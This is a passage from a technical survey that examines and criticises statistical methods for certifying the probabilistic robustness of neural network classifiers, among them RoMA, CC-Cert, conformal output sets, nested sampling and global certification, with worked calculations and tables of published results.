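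Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution. A λ of 1 leaves the shape unchanged, and a smaller λ squeezes the high scores together. RoMA repeats the normality test on the transformed scores and gives no result if they fail again. Otherwise it applies the same transformation to the cut-off, calculates how many standard deviations the cut-off lies above the mean, and reads the failure probability from the normal curve.

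### From a mean and a standard deviation to a probability

Levy and Katz work through an image from CIFAR-10 with 10,000 perturbed copies, pixel changes of up to 0.04 and a cut-off of 0.6. The values of h pass the normality test without a transformation, with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The calculation is

z = (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 ≈ 1.712

P(h ≥ 0.6) = 1 − Φ(1.712) ≈ 0.043

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. (They print 1.741 for z, which gives 0.041.) They report a robustness score of about 96%.

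Under the same fit, h exceeds 0.5 in 49% of draws. A wrong label with more than 50% confidence must be the top label, so p, the probability of a label change used by the other methods, is at least 0.49. The score of 96% is therefore reassuring only if the system raises an alarm whenever its confidence is below 60%.

For a second image, the raw values fail the test. Box-Cox with λ = 0.534 turns them into normal-looking values with a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The cut-off of 0.6 becomes −0.447, which is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability is about 0.0001. In both examples, 10,000 draws are enough to check the answer at least roughly by counting failures. The fit predicts about 430 failures for the first image and about one for the second.

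### A slightly heavier tail

The method is meant for cases where the cut-off is so far out that no draw reaches it. The answer then depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the data. The next table compares the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, a similar bell curve with heavier tails, rescaled to have the same standard deviation. The t distribution gets closer to the normal as its degrees of freedom increase.

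| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean | Normal | t, 30 degrees of freedom | t, 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.712 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 3.71 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 1.712 standard deviations the three curves agree. At 6, the first t distribution gives a failure probability about 390 times the normal one, and the second about 27,000 times. A sample of 1,000 would usually be enough to detect the second's heavier tail, but often not the first's. The first has an excess kurtosis (a standard measure of tail weight, zero for a normal distribution) of 0.23, and estimates from samples of that size have a standard error of about 0.15.

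Failures can also come from a small separate region where the network behaves differently, and the test cannot detect this region if the sample misses it. Suppose one perturbation in 10,000 produces a confident wrong label, while the scores for all the others are normally distributed with the cut-off 6 standard deviations away. A sample of 1,000 contains none of the failures in 90% of runs. In most of those runs, the sample passes the test and RoMA reports about 10⁻⁹, when the true figure is 10⁻⁴. Passing a goodness-of-fit test means only that the test found no evidence against normality within the range of the sample. It does not guarantee the soundness of the score, as Levy and Katz say the Anderson-Darling test does.

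Even when the scores are exactly normal, the sample mean and standard deviation are uncertain. At z = 6 standard deviations and n = 1,000 samples, the standard error of z is about 0.14. Moving z up or down by two standard errors changes the failure probability from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁹, a thirtyfold range. RoMA returns a single estimate of the failure probability with no error probability δ, so the figure is not an upper bound. The estimate can also be too high, because a normal curve never reaches zero and therefore gives a positive failure probability even for an image that has no failures.

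### RoMA's results and accuracy checks

Levy and Katz tested RoMA with VGG16, a standard convolutional classifier, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 1,000 draws per image. Fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed scores before the Box-Cox transformation. With it, the algorithm completed 90% of its runs at a pixel change of 0.04, and 82% in an experiment that varied the size of the change. It failed more often when the change was very small or very large. Levy and Katz suggest that small changes leave the scores almost constant, that large ones spread them almost evenly, and that neither pattern can be made normal.

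The average failure probability ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. It rose with the size of the perturbation and fell with longer training. These averages can only include images on which the algorithm finished, and there is no reason to expect the others to be equally robust. Failure rates of 1% or 2% are also easy to measure by counting, so the experiment gives little information about the tail.

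Four years later, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) made the first comparison with exact answers in *Towards Robust LLMs*. They ran RoMA alongside Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks.

| Network | Exact failure probability | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count, seconds | RoMA, seconds |
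|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 | 487 |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 | 458 |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 | 466 |
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 | 467 |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 | 486 |
| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 | 444 |

Levy and colleagues describe an error of at most 1% as remarkable accuracy, but a plain count of 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 1 percentage point at a failure rate of 10%, and 1.6 points at 55%. The comparison included no network with a failure rate below 10%, where extrapolation would begin to matter. For five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA estimated failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8% in 10 to 15 minutes, but those estimates are unchecked because Exact Count ran out of time on all five.

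### Language models

Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. Both versions classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, the researchers generated up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with others of similar meaning. With only two labels and a cut-off of 0.5, every label change counts as a failure. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of the 1,821 sentences with one version and 75% with the other, and the average failure rates were 2.8% and 3.4%.

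With typing errors in place of synonyms, the scores failed the normality test even after a Box-Cox transformation. RoMA still estimated failure rates of 5.56% and 6.06% from 500 sentences with 500 variants each, close to the exact rates of 5.39% and 6.16%. The exact rates are known because a computer can try every possible error. A sentence of 50 letters, for example, has only 1,250 single-letter replacements. The failure rates were again high enough to estimate by counting failures, and a good match at 5% does not show that the normal curve would also be accurate for failure rates near one in a million.

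### A proposed certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose RoMA and gRoMA, which extends RoMA to whole categories of inputs, as the technical basis for certifying high-risk AI systems. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a set of perturbations, and the developer would then use the two tools to show that the system complies. Their example is a vision system for emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ taken from aviation. They outline the procedure for this example but give no measured results.

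They acknowledge that the method fails when the scores are not normal, and that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. They still call the output a definitive upper bound, which RoMA's calculation doesn't provide. For averages over many images they use Hoeffding's inequality, but a margin of 10⁻⁹ at δ = 0.01 would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The aviation limit is a rate per hour of operation, so a camera that classifies 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, would need a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ per classification.

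When the scores fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest changing the type of perturbation, for example from typing errors to synonyms, until the scores pass. The resulting certificate applies to the new perturbations rather than the original ones. A model that handles synonyms well may still misclassify text with misspelled words, and users will make typing errors whether or not the resulting scores are normally distributed.

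### The Chernoff-Cramér bound

*CC-Cert*, which Mikhail Pautov and colleagues published in 2021, bounds the tail of the scores with an inequality that holds for any distribution, instead of fitting a curve to them. For each perturbed copy, the method records Z, the largest change in any class probability from the original image. The label cannot change while Z is below d, half the gap between the original image's two highest class probabilities, a condition that PRoA later adopted. So p is at most P(Z ≥ d).

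Markov's inequality, the starting point of the Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds for counts, limits this probability to the mean of Z divided by d. Applied to Z directly, this is weak. If Z averages 0.05 and d is 0.15, it shows only that P(Z ≥ d) is at most one third. As with those bounds, it helps to take an exponential first, because large values of Z then stand out more. For any t > 0,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

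E[exp(tZ)] is the exponential moment of Z. The inequality holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right-hand side. If Z is approximately normal with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.02, the best t is 250, which gives a bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

### Estimating the exponential moment

This calculation used the true exponential moment, which in practice is unknown. CC-Cert replaces it with the average of exp(tZ) over 200 draws, and that average can be too low. The algorithm has three steps to guard against this:

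- It computes the bound from 200 draws for each of 500 values of t between 0.0001 and 10,000, and keeps the smallest.
- It repeats this with fresh draws until it has 30 bounds, and keeps the largest.
- It divides the result by 0.9.

The result is too low only if all 30 averages fall below 90% of the true moment. Pautov and colleagues bound the probability of this with an inequality that uses only the mean and variance:

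P(all 30 averages are too low) ≤ [1 / (1 + 0.01·n/C²)]³⁰

Here n is 200, and C is the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. CC-Cert assumes that C is close to 1. Each average then has at most a one-in-three chance of being too low, and the chance that all 30 are too low is below 10⁻¹⁴. If C is 10, the formula allows that chance to be as high as 55%.

In the normal example above, C is about 270,000 at the best t. At that t, the exponential moment comes almost entirely from draws with Z near d, five standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 200 almost never includes one. The largest t at which C is still 1 is about 42, where the bound is 0.022. So in this example the assumption holds only where the bound is too weak to support a claim about rare failures.

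Searching over t makes the problem worse. If every sampled Z is below d, the estimated bound keeps falling towards zero as t grows. In a typical run of the same example, the largest of the 6,000 values of Z would be about 0.124. At t = 10,000 the estimated bound would then be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, although the true probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The proof does not cover this search either, because it treats t as fixed, while the algorithm chooses t for each batch after seeing the draws.

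### Certified accuracies

Pautov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 500 images per experiment. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on transformed images, and certified only images that the network classified correctly. They also tried a grid of 20 values for each perturbation parameter and recorded the share of images that the network classified correctly at every point on the grid. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for certificates at two limits on p.

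| Perturbation | Ordinary: survived grid | Ordinary: 10⁻⁴ | Ordinary: 10⁻¹⁰ | Augmented: survived grid | Augmented: 10⁻⁴ | Augmented: 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% | 65.0% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Contrast, ±40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% | 88.0% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| Rotation, ±10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% | 72.4% | 67.4% | 57.4% |
| Shift, up to 20% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 17.8% |
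| Scaling, 70% to 130% | 57.0% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| Blur | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |

Training on transformed images helped most against blur and, on MNIST, against rotations of up to 50°. For those rotations, it raised the share certified at 10⁻⁴ from 16.4% to 97.6%. It made the CIFAR-10 network less robust to shifts.

If even one of the 200 draws in a batch has Z ≥ d, the bound for that batch is at least 1/200, whatever the value of t. A certificate at 10⁻⁴ therefore means that all 6,000 draws stayed below d. This check searches more finely than the grid and applies a stricter condition, so it should certify somewhat fewer images. That is a simpler explanation for the small differences between the certified shares and the grid results than tight bounds, which Pautov and colleagues infer from them. The large difference for contrast probably comes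 from the stricter condition, since a change in contrast can alter the network's confidence without changing its label.

By the zero-failure rule, 6,000 draws without a failure give a bound of p ≤ 0.00077 at δ = 0.01. The bound in the 10⁻¹⁰ certificates is more than a million times lower for the same draws, and the difference has to come from the assumption about C. Pautov and colleagues also compare CC-Cert with the Clopper-Pearson interval and conclude that CC-Cert gets better bounds from fewer samples because it uses the distribution of Z. CC-Cert does use more information, but the Clopper-Pearson bound holds without the assumption about C.

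The results don't entirely fit the published settings. With t as high as 10,000, a sampled maximum only 0.0023 below d is enough for a certificate at 10⁻¹⁰, so nearly every image certified at 10⁻⁴ should also pass at 10⁻¹⁰. But the reported share of images certified falls by up to 10 points from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰. The code may have used a narrower range of t.

The condition Z < d can also be used as a training target, which requires no tail estimate. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) train networks that they shrink by removing weights, and penalise any weight selection for which Z is large relative to d. The perturbations are changes an image generator makes to a photograph, such as adding a smile to a face. He and Chen report gains of up to 42% in certified robustness over other ways of shrinking a network.

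### Conformal output sets for segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. A street photograph of 720 by 960 pixels therefore requires 691,200 classifications. To show that at most one random perturbation in a thousand changes any of these labels, one could bound each pixel's failure probability separately and add up the bounds. Each bound would then have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

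Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid the sum by reducing each draw to one number. They use conformal inference, which sets an error bound from held-out samples. In the method's basic form, a first set of random perturbations gives a typical value and spread for each of the network's output scores. A calibration set of m fresh draws is then used to set a limit. For each draw, R is the largest distance of any output score from its typical value, relative to that score's spread. The method sorts the m values of R and takes one near the top as the limit. This limit defines a box around the typical outputs, and a new draw falls outside the box only if its R is above the limit.

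With m = 8,000 and the second-largest R as the limit, the guarantee is that at least 99.9% of new perturbations give outputs inside the box, with an error probability δ of 0.003. The calculation is the same as for counted failures. If more than one perturbation in a thousand fell outside the box, the chance of seeing no more than one of them in 8,000 draws would be at most 0.3%. The guarantee holds for any score distribution and any number of pixels.

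| Method | Recorded for each draw | Assumption beyond independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | Whether the label changed | None |
| RoMA | Highest confidence in a wrong label | A normal tail beyond the sample, if necessary after a transformation |
| CC-Cert | Largest change in a class probability | A coefficient of variation near 1 for exp(tZ) |
| Conformal inference | Largest relative deviation of any output | None |

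The box can be much larger than the set of outputs that occur, because it allows every score to take its extreme value at the same time. Hashemi and colleagues therefore form the convex hull of up to 4,000 sampled outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They find the closest point in the hull to each calibration draw, a step they call the clipping block, and use conformal inference to bound the remaining distance. The final set is the hull enlarged by that bound. They first compress the outputs to a few dimensions to keep the computation manageable. An earlier version trained a second, smaller network instead of using the hull, and it ran out of time or memory on the perturbations used here.

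The final set gives a range for each score at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label. If a different label meets this condition, the pixel is non-robust, and if the ranges overlap, it is unknown. The guarantee covers all the robust pixels jointly, so at most one random perturbation in a thousand changes the label of any of them.

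A small test with two outputs used 200,000 calibration draws and a permitted miss rate of 10⁻⁴, or 100 per million. New draws fell outside the final set at a rate of 12 per million. The main experiments used networks with 5 to 15 million parameters on chest X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes. The average time per run ranged from 5.6 to 18.3 minutes.

Counting could give the same kind of guarantee more simply, without bounding any scores. An analyst could list the pixels that never changed in a first sample, then draw 8,000 fresh perturbations and count how many change any pixel on the list. If at most one does, the limit is again one in a thousand at the same δ. The output set is more useful when a later step needs the range of the scores.

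Hashemi and colleagues also compare conformal inference with randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes a vote, on a 66-million-parameter network for street scenes. Conformal inference left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. As they point out, the guarantees differ. Smoothing covers every perturbation up to a given length, but only for the smoothed network, while the conformal guarantee covers 99% of perturbations drawn at random. The random noise was very mild, as in PROVERO's ImageNet tests. The largest perturbation length was 0.82 across 6.3 million input values, or about a twelfth of one brightness step per value if the values run from 0 to 1. Most of the difference in undecided pixels therefore probably comes from the conformal guarantee being weaker.

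## From one input to all inputs: global estimates

A segmentation certificate like those Hashemi and colleagues produce covers hundreds of thousands of pixels, all from one photograph. A deployed classifier receives inputs that nobody has tested, so a claim about those inputs has to treat the input as random too, drawn from some population. Researchers summarise p over that population in several ways that are easy to confuse.

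### Mean, share and random pairs

The mean failure probability is the average of p over the population, which is the chance that a random perturbation of a random input changes the label. The share of fragile inputs is the proportion of the population with p above θ. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) gives another definition, based on how often two randomly drawn inputs that are close together get very different outputs.

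Very different classifiers can have the same mean failure probability of 0.001. One might fail on 0.1% of the perturbations of every input, while another fails on every perturbation of 0.1% of inputs and never on the rest.

| | Every input fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of inputs with p above 0.0005 | 100% | 0.1% |
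| Share of inputs with p above 0.001 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a second perturbation fails if the first did | 0.1% | 100% |

If a network that reads medical scans fails on every scan 0.1% of the time, repeating a scan would nearly always correct the error. But if it always fails on 0.1% of scans, one patient in a thousand gets an unreliable reading however often the scan is repeated. The share depends so heavily on θ that raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 reverses which classifier looks worse.

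Definitions of the mean, like those of p, differ in which label they compare predictions with. Zhao uses the classifier's original prediction, while *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the true label, so its mean is the ordinary error rate on randomly perturbed images.

### One perturbation per fresh input

One can estimate the mean failure probability by drawing an input from the population, perturbing it once, recording whether the label changed, and repeating with a new input. Each trial fails with probability equal to the mean, and the trials are independent, so the binomial bounds for a single image apply unchanged. If the label changes in none of 4,603 trials, the mean is at most 0.001 with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

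Perturbing each input many times is less efficient for a given number of draws. With n inputs and M perturbations of each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/M] / n

Increasing M, the number of perturbations drawn per input, reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the perturbations. If every input has the same p, Var(p) is zero, and another draw from the same input reduces the variance as much as a draw from a new one. If instead 0.1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, the perturbation part is zero, and repeated draws from the same input don't reduce the variance at all.

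Treating repeated draws from the same input as independent is a mistake. Suppose an analyst perturbs 100 images 1,000 times each, sees no failures, and applies the zero-failure rule to all 100,000 draws. The rule gives a mean failure probability of at most 0.000046. If 0.1% of inputs always fail, the true mean is more than twenty times higher, but the analyst would still see no failures 90% of the time.

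The number of fresh inputs often limits the estimate. MNIST has 10,000 test images, enough to bound the mean at about 0.00046 if none fails. The training images cannot be added because the network has already been fitted to them. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so 10,000 frames from one drive provide far less information than 10,000 independent inputs.

### Nested sampling for the share

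Estimating the share requires many perturbations of each input, because a single perturbation gives almost no information about whether that input's p is above θ. The usual design is therefore to sample inputs and then sample many perturbations of each.

Suppose we test 1,000 random inputs with θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Dividing δ equally among the inputs gives each test an error probability of 0.00001. The zero-failure rule then requires 11,508 draws without a failure for each input, or 11.5 million in total. If every input passes, we can conclude that all 1,000 have p ≤ 0.001, with an error probability of 1%. We can then apply the rule again, to inputs instead of perturbations. If more than 0.46% of the population had p above 0.001, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no such input. So at most about 0.46% of the population has p above 0.001, at 99% confidence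 for this second step.

The combined claim can be false only if the sample missed the fragile inputs or a fragile input passed its test. Each has a probability of at most 1%, and these add to at most 2%, so the claim holds with at least 98% confidence. To reach 99%, the analyst can allow each stage an error probability of 0.5%, which raises the number of draws required per input to 12,200 and the limit on the share of fragile inputs to 0.53%.

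The analyst needs to divide δ among the inputs only if they also want a guarantee for each of the 1,000 inputs tested. To bound only the share of fragile inputs in the population, 4,603 draws per input are enough. With that many draws, a fragile input passes with probability at most 1%, so if a share s of the population is fragile, a random input passes with probability at most 1 − 0.99s. All 1,000 pass with probability at most (1 − 0.99s)^1000, which is below 1% once s exceeds 0.464%. This calculation covers both sources of error, so the overall error probability is 1% instead of 2%. The limit is practically the same as before, with 60% fewer draws.

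If fresh inputs are unlimited, perturbing each one once takes fewer draws than perturbing a smaller set repeatedly. By Markov's inequality, if a share s of inputs had p above θ, the mean of p would be above sθ, so an upper bound on the mean also limits s. About a million fresh inputs, perturbed once each without a failure, give the same limit on s as 4.6 million draws on 1,000 inputs.

When some inputs fail their tests, an exact binomial bound on the proportion that fail still gives an upper limit on the share of inputs whose p exceeds θ. This limit can be far too high, because many inputs whose p is well below θ also fail under the zero-failure rule.

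*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reduces the computation needed by using a statistical model. Its algorithm draws inputs from a generator, so it does not run out of new images, and perturbs each one M times to record the mean and spread of its margins. It runs multilevel splitting on only some of the inputs, fits a linear relation between their margins and their estimated failure risk, and uses that relation to predict the risk of the others. It then builds a cumulative curve from the predictions for all the inputs. The curve's accuracy depends on the linear fit, and the curve describes the generator's images, which may differ from those a camera takes.

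### Random pairs of inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso's definition has no perturbation distribution. Both members of a pair come independently from the input distribution, which makes the property global from the start. Write F(x) for the vector of class scores. The network is robust if, for two random inputs x and x′,

P( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

The bars denote distance, r is the radius within which two inputs count as close, and ε is the permitted proportion of violations. The condition inside the probability is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the scores can change but doesn't directly constrain the label. Two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can have different labels even though their scores for the same class are 0.51 and 0.49. A fall from 0.99 to 0.70 may violate the condition without changing the label.

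Mangal and colleagues argue that requiring stability at every input is too strong for real networks, while testing a few chosen inputs leaves the others untested. Measuring stability over random pairs of inputs avoids both problems, but pairs close enough to be useful are very hard to sample. Two independently written digits, for example, almost never agree to within 0.1 in all 784 pixels.

To narrow the search, their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, forming one larger network that takes a pair of inputs. It then uses abstract interpretation, which over-approximates what a program can do, to work backwards from the violation to a set of polyhedra that together contain every violating pair. The algorithm samples inside each polyhedron, rejects pairs that are too far apart, and weights the violations by their probability under the input distribution. If the total exceeds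 ε, it classifies the network as not robust.

The 2019 paper reports no experiments. Its algorithm needs the network's weights and does not account for sampling error in its verdict. The description also omits a step that the conditional definition requires, which is to divide by the probability that a pair of inputs is close. The algorithm also needs a known input distribution. Mangal and colleagues suggest substituting a standard one if necessary, but a uniform distribution over pixel values, for instance, would produce almost nothing but static.

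Conditioning on close pairs also gives less weight to rare inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are daytime images and 10% are night-time images, with each group spread evenly over a region of the same size and shape. Both images in a pair are daytime with probability 0.81 and night-time with probability 0.01, so night-time pairs make up about 1.2% of the close pairs. A network could violate the condition on every pair of night-time images and still be robust at ε = 0.02.

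### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim use the mean again but call it tower robustness, after the tower law of probability, by which the average of conditional averages is the overall average. Tower robustness, T, is the probability that the classifier gives the true label to a random perturbation of a random input. With the same perturbation distribution, T is one minus the mean in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Mu and Lim prefer it because it needs no threshold. T can also combine deterministic and statistical results, because a certified image that is classified correctly contributes exactly 1 to the average.

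They estimate T indirectly. For each test image they run an exact binomial test of whether p, now measured against the true label, is at most θ. Let A be the proportion of images that pass at error probability δ, and S the true share of inputs with p ≤ θ. The published lower bounds are

S > (A − δ)/(1 + δ)

T > (1 − θ)·(A − δ)/(1 + δ)

The bound on T follows from the bound on S. Inputs with p ≤ θ keep the correct label on at least a fraction 1 − θ of their perturbations, and the other inputs contribute at least zero to T.

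The bound on S contains a sign error. A fragile input passes with probability at most δ, so A is at most S + δ(1 − S), which means S is at least (A − δ)/(1 − δ). The published version has a plus sign in the denominator, which makes it valid but loose. With Mu and Lim's default of θ = δ = 0.1, the published bound on T is 0.74 if every image passes, and the corrected bound is 0.90. If A = 0.95, the bounds are 0.70 and 0.85.

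A matching upper bound on T assumes that robust inputs fail the test with probability below δ. No finite number of draws can ensure this for inputs with p just below θ. Even with the assumption, the upper bound at A = 0.95 and the default settings is slightly above 1.

Mu and Lim's example of the test also contains a mistake. With 2 wrong labels in 30 draws and θ = 0.01, the exact test correctly gives no evidence that the failure rate p is below 0.01. Mu and Lim report that the Agresti-Coull interval would instead support robustness because its lower limit is 0.0153. But that limit is evidence that p is above 0.01, so the two methods do not conflict here.

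The experiments covered six training methods on the 10,000 test images in each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with CVaR, which reduces the average loss over the worst random perturbations, had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Training on PGD attacks came second, at slightly above 80%. On MNIST, all the methods did well except ordinary training and small-box training, which aims at deterministic certificates. The small-box network stayed among the lowest even after Mu and Lim added its deterministic certificates to the count.

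These figures measure accuracy and stability together. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the robust networks in the PRoA experiments were 82% to 84% accurate), so much of the ten-point difference may be unrelated to perturbations. A bound of 90.6% is impossible at the default settings, so it must come from smaller values of θ or δ. Mu and Lim observed that lowering θ raised the bound more than lowering δ. If A is unchanged, the published formula predicts the opposite, but the corrected formula agrees with their observation, so their code may use the corrected formula.

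The highest possible lower bound depends on both θ and δ, so a better network tested at θ = 0.1 can score below a worse one tested at θ = 0.01. They nevertheless suggest that analysts can choose both settings freely and still compare networks by their lower bounds.

A direct count avoids these problems. Suppose an analyst perturbs each of the 10,000 test images once and the network still classifies 9,500 of them correctly. The exact binomial lower bound on T is then about 94.5% at δ = 0.01. The count takes 10,000 runs of the network, and the bound also accounts for the randomness in the choice of test images. Mu and Lim's formulas leave out this randomness because they treat A as known.

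### Can samples verify a threshold?

In their comparison of definitions, Mu and Lim list thresholded probabilistic robustness (p ≤ θ at a given input) as "unverifiable from samples". This is right in one sense, because every test on a finite sample needs the allowances δ and η.

The same is true of a claim that T is at least 0.9. Samples can support either claim in the usual statistical sense, and Mu and Lim's own lower bound on T depends on tests of whether p ≤ θ.

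Testing more inputs is enough to estimate the mean, even with one perturbation per input, but it may not be enough to estimate the share. With M perturbations per input, the distribution of failure counts depends only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the M-th power. Two populations that agree on all of these averages therefore cannot be told apart, however many inputs the analyst tests. The two classifiers with a mean of 0.001 are indistinguishable with M = 1 but not with M = 2, because a second failure follows the first 0.1% of the time for one and always for the other. Telling populations apart takes a much larger M when their values of p lie just above or just below θ.

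### Probably approximately global robustness

The global estimates described so far use random perturbations. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample only the inputs and examine each one with a local robustness oracle, which is any tool that returns a distance to the nearest adversarial example, such as an attack or a deterministic verifier. Their results therefore concern adversarial robustness, with a statistical guarantee over the population of inputs.

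The method also uses the confidence of each prediction. A classifier with more than one label must have inputs close to a decision boundary, so no useful network is robust everywhere, but it might be robust where its predictions are confident. For each sampled input, the method records the prediction's confidence c and the distance r that the oracle returns. A counterexample to the pair (r, c) is an input that the network classifies with confidence at least c and that has an adversarial example closer than r. On a plot of distance against confidence, the counterexamples to one pair lie in a corner region with two straight edges.

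The zero-failure rule is enough for a single region fixed in advance. If the region has a probability of at least 0.0001, about 53,000 random inputs will all miss it with probability below 0.005. But the analyst wants to read off the safe distance for every confidence level after seeing the data, so the same sample has to hit every region whose probability is at least 0.0001. A sample that hits every region whose probability is at least ε is called an ε-net.

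There are infinitely many regions, but they can pick out only a limited number of different subsets from a finite sample. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of regions is, equals 2 here. By a standard theorem, s inputs form an ε-net with error probability at most δ′ if

s ≥ (2/(ε·ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ′) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sε/8))]

Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network appears in the formula. Blohm and colleagues use half of δ = 0.01 for this step, so with ε = 0.0001 they need 989,534 inputs. The theorem is general, so its bound is loose. For these corner regions, about 184,000 inputs suffice. One can show this by dividing the confidence scale into 200,000 steps of equal probability and applying the zero-failure rule to one region per step. Every corner region of probability ε contains one of those 200,000 regions that has at least 95%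 of the larger region's probability.

An ε-net alone gives a weak result for very confident predictions, because a region can be improbable simply because few inputs are that confident. The other half of δ therefore goes to a lower bound, p_min, on the probability that a random input has confidence at least c. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the following then holds for every distance r and every confidence level c that meets this bound. If the sample contains no counterexample to (r, c),

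P( distance < r, given confidence ≥ c ) < ε/p_min

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the limit is 1%. The limit is stricter when more inputs have confidence at least c. If half of all inputs do, the limit for them is 0.02%.

The method assigns a new input with confidence c the smallest distance found in the sample at that confidence or above. This estimate is a step function of confidence, and the chance that a random input's distance falls below it is at most ε times the number of steps. The experiments had between 3 and 60 steps, so at ε = 0.0001 the chance is at most 0.6%. This bound is an average over new inputs, so it gives no guarantee for an input that someone has deliberately chosen.

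The strength of the result also depends on the oracle. One of their oracles uses a PGD attack and returns the distance to the first adversarial example it finds. A closer one may exist, so the guarantee covers only what that attack would find. The other uses auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation verifier that never overestimates the safe distance, so the guarantee is of true adversarial robustness. This oracle was slower, so the researchers relaxed ε to 0.0025 and raised p_min to 0.05. These settings need only 31,635 inputs but give a limit of 5%.

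Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters, and checked the results on 10,000 test images. Average run times ranged from 12 seconds to about five hours on a desktop computer. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. The other 19 make up 8% of runs, above the permitted error of 1%. Many of them came from particular splits of the data, and the researchers put the rate at 2.8% after excluding those splits.

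The likely cause is how they obtained their samples. Neither dataset has 989,534 unused images, so they added Gaussian noise to validation images. With five splits of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each validation set probably has about 10,000 images, so each image would have nearly 100 noisy copies. The theorem holds for this noisy distribution, but the sample contains only about 10,000 independent inputs from the population of real photographs. Even for a single region fixed in advance, a clean sample of that size gives a limit of 0.046%, more than four times ε.

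### gRoMA's scores for each class

A single average can hide large differences between classes, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates a separate mean for each class. The tool draws images of one class, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on each remaining image, and averages the local scores.

The formal definition and the algorithm measure different things. The definition counts a perturbed copy as stable if the network's confidence in the original class changes by less than a set amount (0.07 in the experiment). RoMA estimates how often a wrong label gains enough confidence to count as a failure. If a copy's confidence in the right class drops from 0.99 to 0.90, it is unstable by the definition but would not normally be a failure for RoMA.

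The test used a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters and 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class and pixel changes of up to 0.04. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, or mean failure probabilities of 0.48% and 0.09%. The airplane score is not comparable with the score for cats of every kind, because the researchers were interested in aviation and used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200 for that class.

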